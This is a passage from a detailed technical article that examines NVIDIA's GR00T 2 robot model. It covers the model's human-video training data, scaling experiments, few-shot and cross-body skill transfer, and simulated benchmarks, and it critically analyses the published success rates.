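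All of these results are for a VLA. Docca presents RoboTTT as separate research and does not list it among GR00T 2's features. Jiang and colleagues designed the memory to fit many kinds of robot model, and such layers could be added to GR00T 2's diffusion transformer. But a WAM would have to remember predicted and real video as well as movements, and their experiments do not show how well that would work.

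## Training robots on human video

Most of the recordings NVIDIA used to train GR00T 2 show people, not robots. The 12 minutes of human video used for DreamZero showed the same tasks DreamZero was tested on. NVIDIA trained GR00T 2 on about 400,000 hours of much more general human activity, expecting that what the model learned about handling objects would carry over to a robot.

### Why robot data is scarce

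Language model developers could start with the enormous amount of text people had already written for other purposes. Hardly anyone records a robot arm's exact movements except to train robots, so roboticists have to produce nearly all of this data themselves. Collecting it by teleoperation takes an operator's time, a robot's time, a control rig and a prepared scene. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of even a low-cost two-armed station, ALOHA, at about $20,000. Doubling the data takes roughly twice as many stations and operators, or twice as long.

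Ma and colleagues' list of public datasets includes DROID, 350 hours of robot data that 50 people collected over 12 months, and Egocentric-100K, 100,405 hours of video recorded by 14,228 factory workers wearing camera glasses. Each person contributed about seven hours on average in both cases, but it is much easier to give 14,000 people glasses than robots. Ma and colleagues estimate that all public robot data adds up to only about 20,000 hours.

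An hour of teleoperation also contains less activity than an hour of human video, because robot arms move slowly and operators often pause. In Ma and colleagues' 100-hour samples, the human video contained about 45,000 separate actions and the robot data about 8,000. The human video also covered more kinds of places, objects and actions, since a robot usually stays at one workstation and repeats a script.

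Robots with fingers are even harder to teleoperate. Pei (2026) points out in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* that controlling 20 joints remotely is slow and that the operator gets no force feedback.

### What went into GR00T 2

NVIDIA combined three kinds of recording. Antipov (2026), in *Купил RTX 5090, откинулся в кресле и смотришь, как андроид работает*, gives the exact hours for each, which add up to 436,414.

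| Source | Hours | Share | What it records | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric video | 402,730 | 92.3% | The scene, the person's hands and what happens to the objects | Robot movements, force and touch |
| Handheld gripper | 10,184 | 2.3% | The path and opening of a gripper like the robot's | The arm's joint movements and limits |
| Teleoperation | 23,500 | 5.4% | Camera images and the robot's exact movements | Variety, and often touch |

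Handheld-gripper recordings are a compromise between the other two. A person does the task with a gripper similar to the robot's, usually with a camera attached. The camera records roughly what a camera on the robot's wrist would, and the gripper can do only what a robot's gripper can do. But the gripper is not attached to a robot arm, so the recording does not show which joint angles would bring it to the same place, or whether the robot could reach that place.

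Hours are only a rough guide to how much each source contributed, because engineers can show a network some recordings more often than others. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drew a quarter of its training samples from robot data, which made up 16% of its hours. NVIDIA may have done something similar. GR00T 2's 23,500 hours of teleoperation exceed Ma and colleagues' estimate for all public robot data combined. Because the human video supplemented such an unusually large robot dataset, one can't credit the model's abilities to the video alone.

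In NVIDIA's launch post, Docca writes that the training data included only 100,000 hours of human video, but describes it as NVIDIA's *open* video, meaning the public release of Human-1M, so the two figures are compatible. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that this release comes from an internal collection of a million hours and includes head tracking and text descriptions as well as the video and hand tracking. Antipov writes that NVIDIA opened "another" 100,000 hours, as if they were separate from the training data, but Docca's wording comes from NVIDIA itself and is very probably correct.

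It is less clear why NVIDIA used only 402,730 hours if it has a million. Some of the video may have arrived after training began or failed a quality check. Such checks can remove most of the video. Yuan, Guo and colleagues kept 1,853 of about 18,000 hours of raw human video after removing clips with unusable images, hand tracks or camera paths.

### From a moving hand to a training signal

The simplest way to train on a clip of a person is to use only the video part of the loss. The network can then learn that a pushed cup slides and a tilted jug pours, but not which movements of the robot's arm would push the cup. It has to learn that from robot recordings.

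The alternative is to estimate how the person's hand moved and treat the estimate as if it were a robot's movement. Yuan, Guo and colleagues describe one such method in detail. They start with the position and orientation of the wrist and the five fingertips in every frame. A camera on someone's head moves constantly, so a hand resting on a table seems to drift about in the picture. To remove this effect, they work out where the wrist is in the room and express its movement from the viewpoint the camera had at the start:

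$$\Delta p_w(t) = R_{c,0}^{\top}\,\big(p_w(t) - p_w(0)\big).$$

Here $p_w(t)$ is the wrist's position in the room at time $t$, and $R_{c,0}$ is a matrix giving the camera's orientation at the start. Multiplying by its transpose, $R_{c,0}^{\top}$, turns directions in the room into directions relative to that orientation. If the wrist moves ten centimetres straight ahead, the result is the same whether the person was facing north or east.

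The fingertips get a similar treatment, with the wrist as the point of reference:

$$p_{f|w}(t) = R_w(t)^{\top}\big(p_f(t) - p_w(t)\big),$$

where $p_f(t)$ is the fingertip's position and $R_w(t)$ the wrist's orientation. Closing the hand therefore looks the same to the network wherever the arm happens to be. Three numbers describe each position and six describe each orientation. With six points on each hand, two hands take $2 \times 6 \times 9 = 108$ numbers. Yuan, Guo and colleagues calculate the same 108 numbers from a robot's joint angles, so one network can train on people and robots together. For robots with simple grippers, Ma and colleagues convert the human hand into the position, orientation and opening of a gripper.

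NVIDIA trained N1.7 on tracked hand motion. GR00T 2 probably learned from both hand tracking and the video itself, though neither 易 nor Docca confirms this. 易 emphasises that GR00T 2 can learn from ordinary human video and so depends less on recordings with control data, which suggests training on the video alone. But the public part of the training data includes hand tracking, and it would be odd for NVIDIA to collect these labels and not use them. Whether GR00T 2 used the hand labels affects how much credit the WAM design deserves, because a VLA can also train on video with such labels.

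NVIDIA has released EgoHand, a tool for producing such labels. It reconstructs the three-dimensional pose and shape of a hand from the video of a single first-person camera, without gloves or markers. Docca reports that EgoHand was downloaded over 40,000 times in its first two weeks. *诺亦腾机器人高精度手部数据开放*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), reports that part of the training data came from Noitom Robotics, a motion-capture company, which recorded first-person video together with hand positions accurate to less than a millimetre. That figure applies to the training data, not to EgoHand's output. With only one camera, a model must estimate the positions of fingers hidden behind an object or the hand itself, and these are often the fingers used to perform the task.

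Another new tool, the Video to Data workflow, turns human video into simulated robot demonstrations. Docca describes it in a single sentence and adds that NVIDIA has set up a public challenge to improve it. Such conversions generally have to rebuild the objects and hand motion in a simulator, then find robot movements that have the same effect on the objects. The advantage over hand labels is that the output is robot movements, which the physics engine can check, but errors can enter at every stage, including the simulation of contact.

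### How much more video helps

NVIDIA tested whether training GR00T 2 on more human video improves it. 易 reports that the model's average progress on 72 physical-robot tasks, a large number for this kind of test, rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of human video grew.

易 reports a 20-point rise in progress but not the amounts of video compared, and the result means little without them. If NVIDIA went from 1,000 hours to the full 402,730, the amount doubled between eight and nine times, and each doubling added a little over two percentage points on average. If it started from 20,000 hours, each doubling added more than four. 易 calls the experiment controlled but does not specify what NVIDIA held constant. If the models with more video also trained for longer, the extra training may explain some of the gain. 易 also does not explain how NVIDIA scored progress, so the rise could mean that the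 robot finished many more tasks, or mostly that it got further on tasks it still failed.

EgoScale, the research behind N1.7, is an earlier experiment of the same kind. It trained a VLA on human video with tracked hand and wrist motion, covering more than 20 categories of activity from manufacturing to healthcare. Average task completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. NVIDIA called the result the first scaling law for robot dexterity. As Pei describes it, the law relates hours of video to the error in predicted movements rather than to task completion, which also improved.

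Each doubling of the hours of human video in EgoScale raised the robot's score by nine or ten points on average. At that rate, the robot would reach a perfect score at about 160,000 hours, far less video than GR00T 2 used, so the gains on any fixed set of tasks must eventually shrink. GR00T 2's 70% comes from a different and possibly harder set of tasks, so the two results can't be plotted on a single curve.

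To compare human video with robot data, Ma and colleagues trained one WAM on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of recordings from various robots. They then post-trained both on 1,500 demonstrations of 15 tasks with AgiBot's two-armed robot. They mainly measured each model's error in predicting the robot's movements in recordings it had not trained on.

On the 15 familiar tasks, the errors were similar, at 0.0067 with human video and 0.0071 with robot data. On 25 tasks not included in the post-training, the error was about 20% lower with human video (0.0204) than with robot data (0.0254). Each doubling of the human video, from 100 up to 5,000 hours, reduced the error by 2 to 3%, with no sign of levelling off. More robot data made almost no difference on the unfamiliar tasks.

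This is good evidence that variety in the training data matters more than a body that matches the robot's, at least in early training. But the comparison may favour human video. Ma and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the robot data but describe no such precaution for the human video, and thousands of hours of daily life probably include people sorting fruit and putting down cups.

Ma and colleagues' tests on a physical robot are also easy to misread. The model trained on human video succeeded in 92.5% of attempts with familiar objects and 90.0% with new ones, compared with 40.0% and 0% for a model that had no robotics pretraining of either kind. Their abstract gives these differences right after the words "the same amount of pretraining data", which suggests a comparison with robot data that they did not make on the physical robot.

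EgoStudy gives more reason for caution. Yuan, Guo and colleagues kept the robot data and the length of training fixed and varied only the amount of human video, from about 19 hours (1% of their collection) to all 1,853 hours. They trained both a VLA and a WAM, and measured errors in predicted wrist position, wrist rotation and fingertip position separately. More human video lowered the wrist position errors by 10 to 20%, but did not consistently lower errors in wrist rotation or fingertip position.

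| Experiment | Model | Hours of human video | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T 2, reported by 易 | WAM | not given | Progress on 72 tasks, physical robots | 50% to 70% |
| EgoScale | VLA | 1,000 to 20,000 | Task completion, physical robots | 0.30 to 0.71 |
| HumanScale | WAM | 100 to 5,000 | Movement error, unfamiliar tasks | 0.0234 to 0.0204 |
| EgoStudy | VLA | 19 to 1,853 | Success rate, simulation | 38.3% to 43.8% |
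| EgoStudy | WAM | 19 to 1,853 | Success rate, simulation | 39.6% to 45.4% |

EgoScale and EgoStudy reach different conclusions about whether human video improves robots' finger control. NVIDIA presents EgoScale as evidence that it improves dexterity, including on hands with 22 independent joint movements. In EgoStudy, Yuan, Guo and colleagues found reliable gains only in moving the hand to the right place. The quantity of data may explain the difference, since the amounts tested in EgoScale start roughly where EgoStudy's end. The quality of the labels may also matter. The recordings behind N1.7 came from people wearing cameras on their heads and wrists, with hand tracking, whereas EgoStudy relied partly on hand positions estimated from older public video. Yuan, Guo and colleagues suspect that errors in these estimates hide small finger movements. A third possibility is that EgoScale's robots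 completed more tasks largely because they reached for objects more accurately, which task completion alone can't distinguish from better finger control.

Other work covered in Pei's survey suggests that the kind of human data matters at least as much as the amount. In the Liber-0 project, 10,000 hours recorded with gloves were more useful than 2 million hours of web video. In DexWild, a policy did worse with a 5:1 ratio of human to robot data than with 2:1. GR00T 2 has about 17 hours of egocentric video for each hour of teleoperation. That ratio may not be a problem, because NVIDIA can adjust how often each source appears and post-train on robot data, but adding video won't necessarily help.

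### Whether WAMs gain more than VLAs

EgoStudy is the only one of these experiments that compares VLAs with WAMs, and its VLA improved more as the amount of human video increased. The VLA's wrist error fell by 20.2% on recordings from a physical robot and 14.6% on simulated ones, while the WAM's fell by 18.8% and 9.6%. The WAM was still more accurate overall. NVIDIA's case for GR00T 2 might lead one to expect that WAMs benefit more from human video, but the smaller improvement in EgoStudy's WAM does not support this.

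Yuan, Guo and colleagues conclude that VLAs gain more than WAMs from additional human video. Their results for completed tasks make this less convincing, because success rates after post-training rose by nearly the same amount, 5.5 points for the VLA and 5.8 for the WAM. Each rate comes from 240 simulated attempts and has a standard error of about three points, so neither gain is much larger than chance could produce.

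The researchers found a plausible reason why a WAM might gain less from human video. As the amount of human video increased, the VLA's internal representations of human and robot scenes became more alike, but the WAM's did not. A VLA only has to output a movement, so it can ignore whether the hand in the picture is human or robotic. A WAM has to predict what the hand will look like, so it may have to represent the two differently.

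The size of the video generator also seems to matter. When Yuan, Guo and colleagues replaced their 14-billion-parameter generator with a 5-billion-parameter one from the Wan 2.2 family, the WAM benefited little from more human video. But Ma and colleagues saw steady gains with a Wan 2.2 model whose size they don't specify, so a weaker generator may not fully explain the result.

EgoStudy does not test the WAM's ability to learn from unlabelled video, because every human clip had hand labels. A fair test for GR00T 2 would train a VLA on all the labelled video and a WAM on both the labelled and unlabelled video.

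### Different hands and no sense of touch

Human hands differ from robot hands, which limits what robots can learn from human video. A person may pick up a coin by sliding it to the edge of a table with one finger and catching it with the thumb, which a two-fingered gripper cannot copy. Video also does not record force directly. A hand opening a tight jar looks much like a hand opening a loose one, but the robot has to grip them differently. O'Shei lists joint torques, touch and the limits of a particular robot's motors among the things that human video lacks. Hand tracking helps with the difference in shape because software can map the motion onto a robot's body, but it does not measure force.

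Ma and colleagues reply that human video can provide broad experience of objects and places, while a smaller amount of robot data adapts the model to a particular robot's body. In their tests on physical robots, this worked for placing a cup, sorting fruit and vegetables, and stamping, none of which takes fine finger control.

The objection is still strong for delicate work. EgoStudy found no consistent improvement in fingertip predictions, as one would expect if human video teaches a robot where to put its hand but not how to handle contact. Pei's survey finds little evidence that contact-heavy skills transfer between differently shaped hands without further training. According to Antipov, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning after the main training for three precise insertion tasks, so it seems to accept that video is not enough for such work.

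Researchers are also trying to record the missing information. Some use gloves or wearable frames that match the joints of a robot hand. Some robots also have a separate, faster controller that responds to contact while the main policy plans the movement. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) presents 100 hours of people at work, mostly in professional settings, with first-person video, body and finger motion, and touch recorded together. GR00T 2's training data contains about 4,000 times as much human video as this dataset.

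## Learning new tasks from few demonstrations and across robot bodies

A laboratory that wants its robot to lay filter paper in a funnel could use GR00T 2 in several ways. An engineer can type the instruction and let the robot try it zero-shot. She can steer the robot through the task a few times and post-train the model on the recordings. Or she can film herself lining the funnel by hand and train the robot on the video. NVIDIA's launch material presents these abilities together, but they need different data, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

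### The 50-task test

NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot in the test had never performed. 易 reports that the average success rate was 40% zero-shot, 71% after post-training on one demonstration per task, and 95% after five. The five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data, and the post-training took about 30 minutes on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. NVIDIA's researchers used 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations to post-train DreamZero for a specific job.

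One demonstration cut the failure rate from 60% to 29%, and four more cut it to 5%. These gains are too large to be due to chance, because even with five attempts per task, or 250 in all, the standard error of each average would be at most about three percentage points.

It is harder to tell how difficult the tasks were, because Docca, 易 and Antipov do not list them. They also do not give the number of attempts. The five demonstrations took under three minutes, or less than 36 seconds each on average, so the tasks must have been short. Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots avec seulement cinq* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report by the website Interesting Engineering, gives a success rate of 40% for short tasks on a robot arm called YAM. This matches the zero-shot average, so NVIDIA may have run much or all of the test on that arm.

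According to the same summary, success on those short tasks rose from 40% to 92% when the model received visual guidance, which marks on the image where to grasp an object and where to put it down. If that is right, in most of the zero-shot failures the robot could make the movements but lacked information about which object to pick up or where to put it. A demonstration also supplies this information, so part of the jump from 40% to 71% may come from clarifying the task rather than from teaching the robot how to move.

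This would be especially likely if NVIDIA post-trained a separate copy of the model for each task, because a copy with only one job hardly needs to understand the instruction. A single model trained on all 50 tasks would still have to tell them apart, so 95% would be more impressive. The accounts of the launch are compatible with either procedure. They also don't specify how far the test objects were from their positions in the demonstrations, which matters a great deal when a model has only five examples to learn from.

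The tasks were new to the robot but not necessarily to the model, because GR00T 2's 402,730 hours of human video probably include people doing many of them. Ye and colleagues ran a stricter test on the Franka, using only verbs absent from the robot data. DreamZero scored 22.5% on that test. GR00T 2's 40% is higher, but the two tests are too different to show the size of the improvement.

A 95% success rate is excellent after half an hour of training but still low for a factory. A robot repeating a 30-second task would fail about six times an hour. If a job required ten such tasks in a row, with no chance to correct a mistake, the robot would finish it about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Success rates are lower for harder tasks. Antipov reports that a pair of Sharpa robot hands, each with 22 independent joint movements, installed memory modules for NVIDIA's GB300 servers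 with 85% success and assembled a toy truck with 65%. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reach 88 to 96% success on three precise insertion tasks.

### Completing a task "at least once"

Docca's post leaves out GR00T 2's 40% zero-shot success rate, which is the average share of attempts that succeeded. It states instead that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks, or 80%, "at least once" without task-specific demonstrations.

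Let $p$ be the chance of success in a single attempt and $k$ the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $k = 5$, this is $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$. A robot that fails 60% of its attempts would complete about 46 of 50 equally difficult tasks at least once, given five attempts at each. With ten attempts, it would complete nearly all of them. An "at least once" score can rise simply because testers allowed more attempts, so it means little without the number of attempts.

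In practice, some tasks are harder than others, which lowers the score. Suppose the robot has a 70% chance of success on 25 of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other 25. The average is still 40%, but with five attempts at each task, the robot would on average complete only about 35 tasks at least once.

If both of NVIDIA's figures come from the same attempts, the robot made at least 100 attempts, or two for each of the 50 tasks, because completing 40 different tasks requires at least 40 successes and its success rate was 40%. Two per task would be enough only if the robot succeeded exactly once on each of those 40 tasks, so NVIDIA probably made three or more. The robot's success rate on the 40 tasks would be 50%, because it never completed the other ten. A similar new task would have a one in five chance of being like those ten, and otherwise the robot would succeed on about half its attempts.

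A person also has to notice each failure and put everything back before the robot can try again. This takes a few seconds for a dropped toy, but a bent connector or spilled liquid may make a second attempt impossible.

### How other models learn from a few demonstrations

The closest rival result comes from Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 model. Le Fil Robotique reports that it had an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as unscrewing a jar lid and stacking cups, after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. This requires no post-training because the demonstration goes into the model's context, the recent data it uses to choose its movements, like an example in a language model's prompt. The success rate rose to 83% with five minutes of data per task, equivalent to 10 to 50 demonstrations, and ten small updates to the model's parameters.

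GR00T 2 has higher scores, at 71% with one demonstration and 95% with less than three minutes of data, but each company chose its own tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable. GEN-1.5 can also begin work as soon as the demonstration ends, whereas GR00T 2 needs time to post-train. This may make GEN-1.5 more useful for a robot that gets a different job every few minutes, even at a lower success rate.

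Other results show how much success depends on the tasks and the earlier training. *Inline Memory Meets Reusable Skills* (2026) introduces Optimus-R, a model pretrained in simulation that keeps a bank of reusable skills. The researchers adapted it to nine tasks on a physical two-armed robot and tested it 20 times on each. With 20 demonstrations per task, four times as many as GR00T 2 had, it succeeded 33.3% of the time. That was 13.9 percentage points better than π0.5, the model that did well at folding towels. Without testing the models on the same tasks, we can't tell whether GR00T 2 is a far better learner or the nine tasks, some of which involve several stages, are far harder than NVIDIA's 50.

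Five demonstrations can also be enough for much smaller projects. *BooST* (2026) pretrained a model on recordings from a Franka arm, then adapted it to a UR3 arm with five demonstrations for each of four tasks. The model did better than the other methods tested. Some of those methods had learned skills as sequences of joint velocities, which were useless on a robot controlled by gripper positions. How a model stores a skill therefore matters as much as the number of demonstrations, particularly when the skill has to transfer to another robot.

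### How X-Adapt works

X-Adapt, short for cross-adaptation, is NVIDIA's name for teaching a robot a task through demonstrations by a person or a different machine. The robot can't simply copy the movements. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describes the general problem as preserving the intended result while changing how it is achieved. For filter paper, the result is a wet paper lining that sits flat in the funnel, regardless of how many fingers the hand placing it has.

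Press accounts give only the outline of the method. Together with what NVIDIA has published about its earlier models, they suggest the following steps:

1. NVIDIA pretrains GR00T 2 on human video, handheld-gripper recordings and teleoperation, so the model learns about similar activities in many bodies.
2. Engineers collect general movement data from the target robot. The data doesn't have to include the new task. It teaches the model how the robot's joints move and what its cameras record as they do.
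3. A person demonstrates the new task, either with bare hands or with a handheld gripper.
4. Engineers post-train the model on these demonstrations.
5. The target robot attempts the task, using its own cameras and joints.

Dividing a WAM into video prediction and inverse dynamics helps explain why this could work. The person's demonstration mainly improves the video factor, $p(v_{1:T} \mid o, l)$, because it shows what should happen to the paper and the funnel. The robot's general movement data improves the inverse-dynamics factor, $p(a_{1:H} \mid v_{1:T}, o, l)$, because it shows which joint movements produce which changes in the video. At run time, the current images show the robot's hands, so the model should predict video of those hands performing the task. GR00T 2 uses one network for both factors, so the separation won't be this clean in practice.

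Step 4 is the least certain. NVIDIA might train on the video alone, as Ye and colleagues did with DreamZero, or convert the tracked motion of the person's hands into movements for the robot. With a handheld gripper, the conversion is easier. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how UMI, a widely used handheld gripper, makes recordings that different arms can carry out. It stores the gripper's path in relative terms. If the matrix $T_t$ describes the gripper's position and orientation at time $t$, the recorded movement over the next $j$ time steps is

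$$T_t^{-1}\, T_{t+j},$$

which is the change as measured from the gripper itself. An instruction such as "five centimetres forward, then turn a little to the left" has the same meaning on any arm. Each robot's own software then computes the joint angles that bring its gripper to the right place.

### Filter paper and a toy truck

In a chemistry experiment, a robot with two five-fingered hands laid filter paper in a funnel and wetted it. It learned the task only from people, without teleoperated demonstrations, and succeeded in 65% of attempts. In the other experiment, the YAM arm assembled a toy dump truck with 60% success after training on demonstrations with a UMI gripper, which Antipov describes as completely different from the arm's own.

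The filter paper task is more interesting because the robot had to learn to handle wet paper, which is thin and tears easily, from demonstrations by bare human hands. Human video has helped least reliably with finger control, so a 65% success rate is encouraging. However, the robot's hands had five fingers, which makes them about as similar to human hands as robot hands get. The truck task required a smaller change of body, since one gripper replaced another and only the arm had to be added.

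Both results are hard to interpret without a baseline. GR00T 2 averaged 40% on new tasks with no demonstrations, so it might have had some success with the filter paper before learning from the chemists. A zero-shot score on the same two tasks would show how much the demonstrations helped, and a score after five teleoperated demonstrations would show how much performance was lost by using human demonstrations instead of teleoperated ones. The published accounts don't include either score or the number of attempts. If there were 20 attempts, which is common in robotics, 13 successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 43% to 82%.

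### What "without robot demonstrations" means

GR00T 2 learned from 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation before the skill-transfer test. Docca writes that the model learns from human demonstrations and transfers skills between robot bodies "without robot demonstrations", which is accurate only in the sense that the target robot had no demonstrations of the task being tested. 易 adds that the target robot still needs some general movement data so that the model can adapt to its hardware.

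易 does not give the amount, but NVIDIA's earlier work offers some guidance. Ye and colleagues first trained DreamZero on the AgiBot G1, then adapted it to the YAM with 30 minutes of *play data*, which usually means recordings of an operator moving the robot and handling objects without a set task. They report that DreamZero could still attempt new tasks zero-shot on the YAM. EgoScale, the research behind N1.7, needed more data to transfer skills from people to robots. Pei says NVIDIA used about four hours of robot data and 50 hours of human recordings, in which people wore gloves, wrist trackers and wrist cameras placed like those on the robot. A laboratory could collect half an hour of play data in a morning. Recording 50 hours with special equipment is a much larger project, though it has to be done only once for each kind of robot.

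The half of Docca's sentence about transferring skills between robot bodies has less support. In both X-Adapt experiments, people, not robots, gave the demonstrations, using their bare hands in one and a handheld gripper in the other. The best evidence for transfer between robots is still DreamZero's uncertain gain from 20 minutes of another robot's video.

Such a result is also less impressive the more closely the robot's existing skills resemble the new one. *DreamX* (2026) taught a robot to close the upper drawer of a cabinet from human videos alone, and it completed every step of the task. But the robot already had demonstrations of closing the lower drawer, and of closing drawers when both were open, so the human videos only had to show it a variation on something it could already do. Similarly, the filter-paper result would be less impressive if GR00T 2's general movement data included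 picking up sheets of paper than if it included only blocks and cups.

A stricter test would allow no training on the target robot. *SkelWAM* (2026) runs such a test in simulation, using ten tasks from LIBERO. The model learns only from a Franka arm, then has to control ten other arms without demonstrations or further training. Nine of these have rigid links, and one is a continuum arm, which bends along its whole length. SkelWAM draws each robot as a skeleton and predicts how the skeleton should move, and a separate decoder for each body turns the prediction into commands. The method still needs to know the shape of each arm, but an engineer can get that from the manufacturer's drawings. Nothing published about X-Adapt shows that it could pass this kind of test.

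### Which parts of a skill can move between bodies

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EXE*, start from the view that only part of a movement is worth sharing. They divide each movement $a$ into two groups of numbers,

$$a = \big[\,a^{(s)} \;\big|\; a^{(p)}\,\big].$$

The shared group, $a^{(s)}$, contains the 3D position of each wrist or gripper, measured from the head camera, which comes to six numbers for two arms. The private group, $a^{(p)}$, contains everything else, such as finger angles and wrist orientation. A human movement takes 102 numbers in this system, so 96 of them are private.

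A small network converts the shared group into codes from a common list, and it learns this list from human and robot data together. The private group has a separate list for each kind of body. The main model predicts only the shared codes when it trains on human video, and both shared and private codes when it trains on robot data.

Position alone can be misleading, because two bodies may do the same thing along different paths. Cai and colleagues give the example of a person grasping a cup from above with five fingers and a robot clamping it from the side. To help the network recognise these as the same action, they compare every human movement with every robot movement in a training batch and push the similarity of each pair's codes towards the similarity of the pair's written instructions. They report consistent gains over training without human video, both with grippers and with many-jointed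 hands. The design fits EgoStudy's results for wrists and fingers.

Other models try to share more across bodies. *XPACE* (2026), which like GR00T 2 predicts video and movements together, describes people and a humanoid robot in the same terms, including hand pose, finger bending and torso position. Simple input and output layers for each body connect these descriptions to a shared network. This is practical because the humanoid's arms and hands correspond directly to a person's, which would not be true of a two-fingered gripper.

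Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EgoX*, extend the idea to bodies that look nothing like people. They track the points that touch objects, such as the fingertips of a hand, the contact points of a gripper or those of a tool, and measure them from the wrist. The policy for a body $e$ is a chain of three parts:

$$\pi^e = \Psi^e \circ G_\theta \circ \Phi^e.$$

Each body $e$ has its own encoders $\Phi^e$, which convert its sensor readings into a common format, and its own decoders $\Psi^e$, which produce its commands. The network $G_\theta$ between them does most of the computation and is the same for every robot and for people.

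Niu and colleagues tested five tasks on six robots, including a humanoid, a four-legged robot and an arm with a fixed tool, in 13 combinations. Pretraining on all the bodies raised average task progress to 0.80, from 0.63 with training from scratch. In conditions unlike the training data, it rose from 0.53 to 0.77. This is good evidence that experience from other bodies helps, especially in unfamiliar situations. Every model in EgoX also trained on demonstrations of the task by the target robot, so the results don't show that such experience can replace a robot's own.

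In a training task that bears directly on the design of GR00T 2, EgoX's shared network also has to predict a compressed description of what the robot's cameras and joint sensors will record next. Adding this task raised progress from 0.63 to 0.78 in seven of the combinations and made the network's internal representations of different bodies more alike. The representations in EgoStudy's WAM did not become more alike as human video was added, perhaps because the WAM had to generate full images, while EgoX predicts only a summary. If so, predicting the future helps transfer between bodies, but predicting full images may hinder it.

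### Adapting a model to a new robot

Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a VLA released in July. The company says it can adapt to completely new bodies with a few hours of data. The website gmagazine reports that adapting it to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples, and that Google has demonstrated it on the Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen platforms. The two descriptions are consistent if each example takes about a minute, since 200 would then take a little over three hours.

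Google's 200 examples introduce its model to an unfamiliar body, whereas NVIDIA's five demonstrations teach a new task to a robot whose body GR00T 2 may already know. The difference between the two numbers therefore doesn't mean that GR00T 2 learns 40 times faster. Google's figure is more comparable to DreamZero's 30 minutes of play data, or to the general movement data that X-Adapt requires.

| Model | What was new | Data from the target robot | Result |
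|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T 2 | Task | 5 demonstrations, under 3 minutes | 95% success on 50 tasks |
| GEN-1.5 | Task | 5 minutes, equal to 10–50 demonstrations | 83% success on 10 tasks |
| Optimus-R | Task, after training in simulation | 20 demonstrations | 33.3% success on 9 tasks |
| GR00T 2 with X-Adapt | Task, shown by people | General movement data, amount not given | 65% success on filter paper |
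| DreamZero | Body | 30 minutes of play data | Could still attempt new tasks zero-shot |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Body | Fewer than 200 examples, a few hours | Demonstrated on three platforms |

Even the two body-adaptation results in the table can't be compared fairly. DreamZero moved from one robot with two-fingered grippers to another, while gmagazine reports that Google's model can adapt to bodies with drastically different shapes, sensors and joints. *Physical AI* says the zero-shot scores of research models that share skills across robots can't be compared directly either, because the models differ too much in the data they get from the target robot and in how they control it.

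The benefit of other robots' data also depends on how much data a robot has of its own. *Physical AI* reports that RT-1-X, an earlier model trained on recordings from many kinds of robot, did better than the original method in four of five settings where data was scarce. Where data was plentiful, it did not surpass RT-1, a model trained for the particular robot. X-Adapt is therefore likely to be most useful in a robot's first days on a job. A factory that already has thousands of hours of recordings from its own robots may gain little from adding data from others.

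## Benchmarks and what a leaderboard place shows

Benchmarks test every model on the same tasks under the same rules, unlike developers' own tests, which can't show how GR00T 2 ranks against GEN-1.5 or Optimus-R. NVIDIA claims in its launch post that GR00T 2 ranks in the top three on four benchmarks: RoboCasa365, RoboLab, RoboDojo and MolmoSpaces.

All four test mostly or entirely in simulation. A developer may have dozens of versions of a model to compare but only a few robots to run them on. *X2Real* (2026) points out that physical results are also hard to reproduce because laboratories differ in their robots, rooms and procedures.

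### How a simulated benchmark works

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of the same name that NVIDIA researchers built on Isaac Lab. A *scene* fixes which objects are on the table and where each one lies. A *task* adds an instruction, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and a script that defines success. The tester then picks a robot, a policy, the camera positions and the lighting. The policy receives simulated camera images and moves the simulated arm, while the physics engine computes what happens to the banana. The simulator stores the exact position of every object, so the script can check the result automatically. The standard test repeats each of 120 tasks ten times, for 1,200 attempts in all.

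RoboLab also scores task progress. Its script divides a pick-and-place into grasping the object, holding it over the target, dropping it and finishing.

A script can only check for what its author thought of. In one attempt that RoboLab counted as a success, the robot dropped a milk jug too early, missing the bin, and put an orange in the bin without being asked to. RoboLab records such errors separately, but they don't lower the success rate.

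### The four benchmarks

The most important difference between the four benchmarks is whether a model may be trained on the benchmark's own data. Yang and colleagues criticise older benchmarks such as LIBERO for training and testing models in nearly identical scenes, where a high score may reflect familiarity with the simulator. They tested policies trained on DROID, which contains only recordings of physical robots.

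*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) provides over 2,000 hours of simulated training data, recorded in 2,500 kitchens whose floor plans copy 50 American homes listed on Zillow. Its test has 50 tasks. Eighteen need a single skill, such as opening a drawer, and the other 32 need several in sequence, up to 15 steps. Sixteen of the sequences are absent from the training data. After training on the data for 300 tasks, GR00T N1.5 succeeded 43.0% of the time on the single-skill tasks, 9.6% on the sequences it had trained on and 4.4% on the new ones. Its average of 20.0% was the best of four models, but more than three quarters of that came from the 18 single-skill tasks. A model could therefore rank higher without getting better at multi-step tasks.

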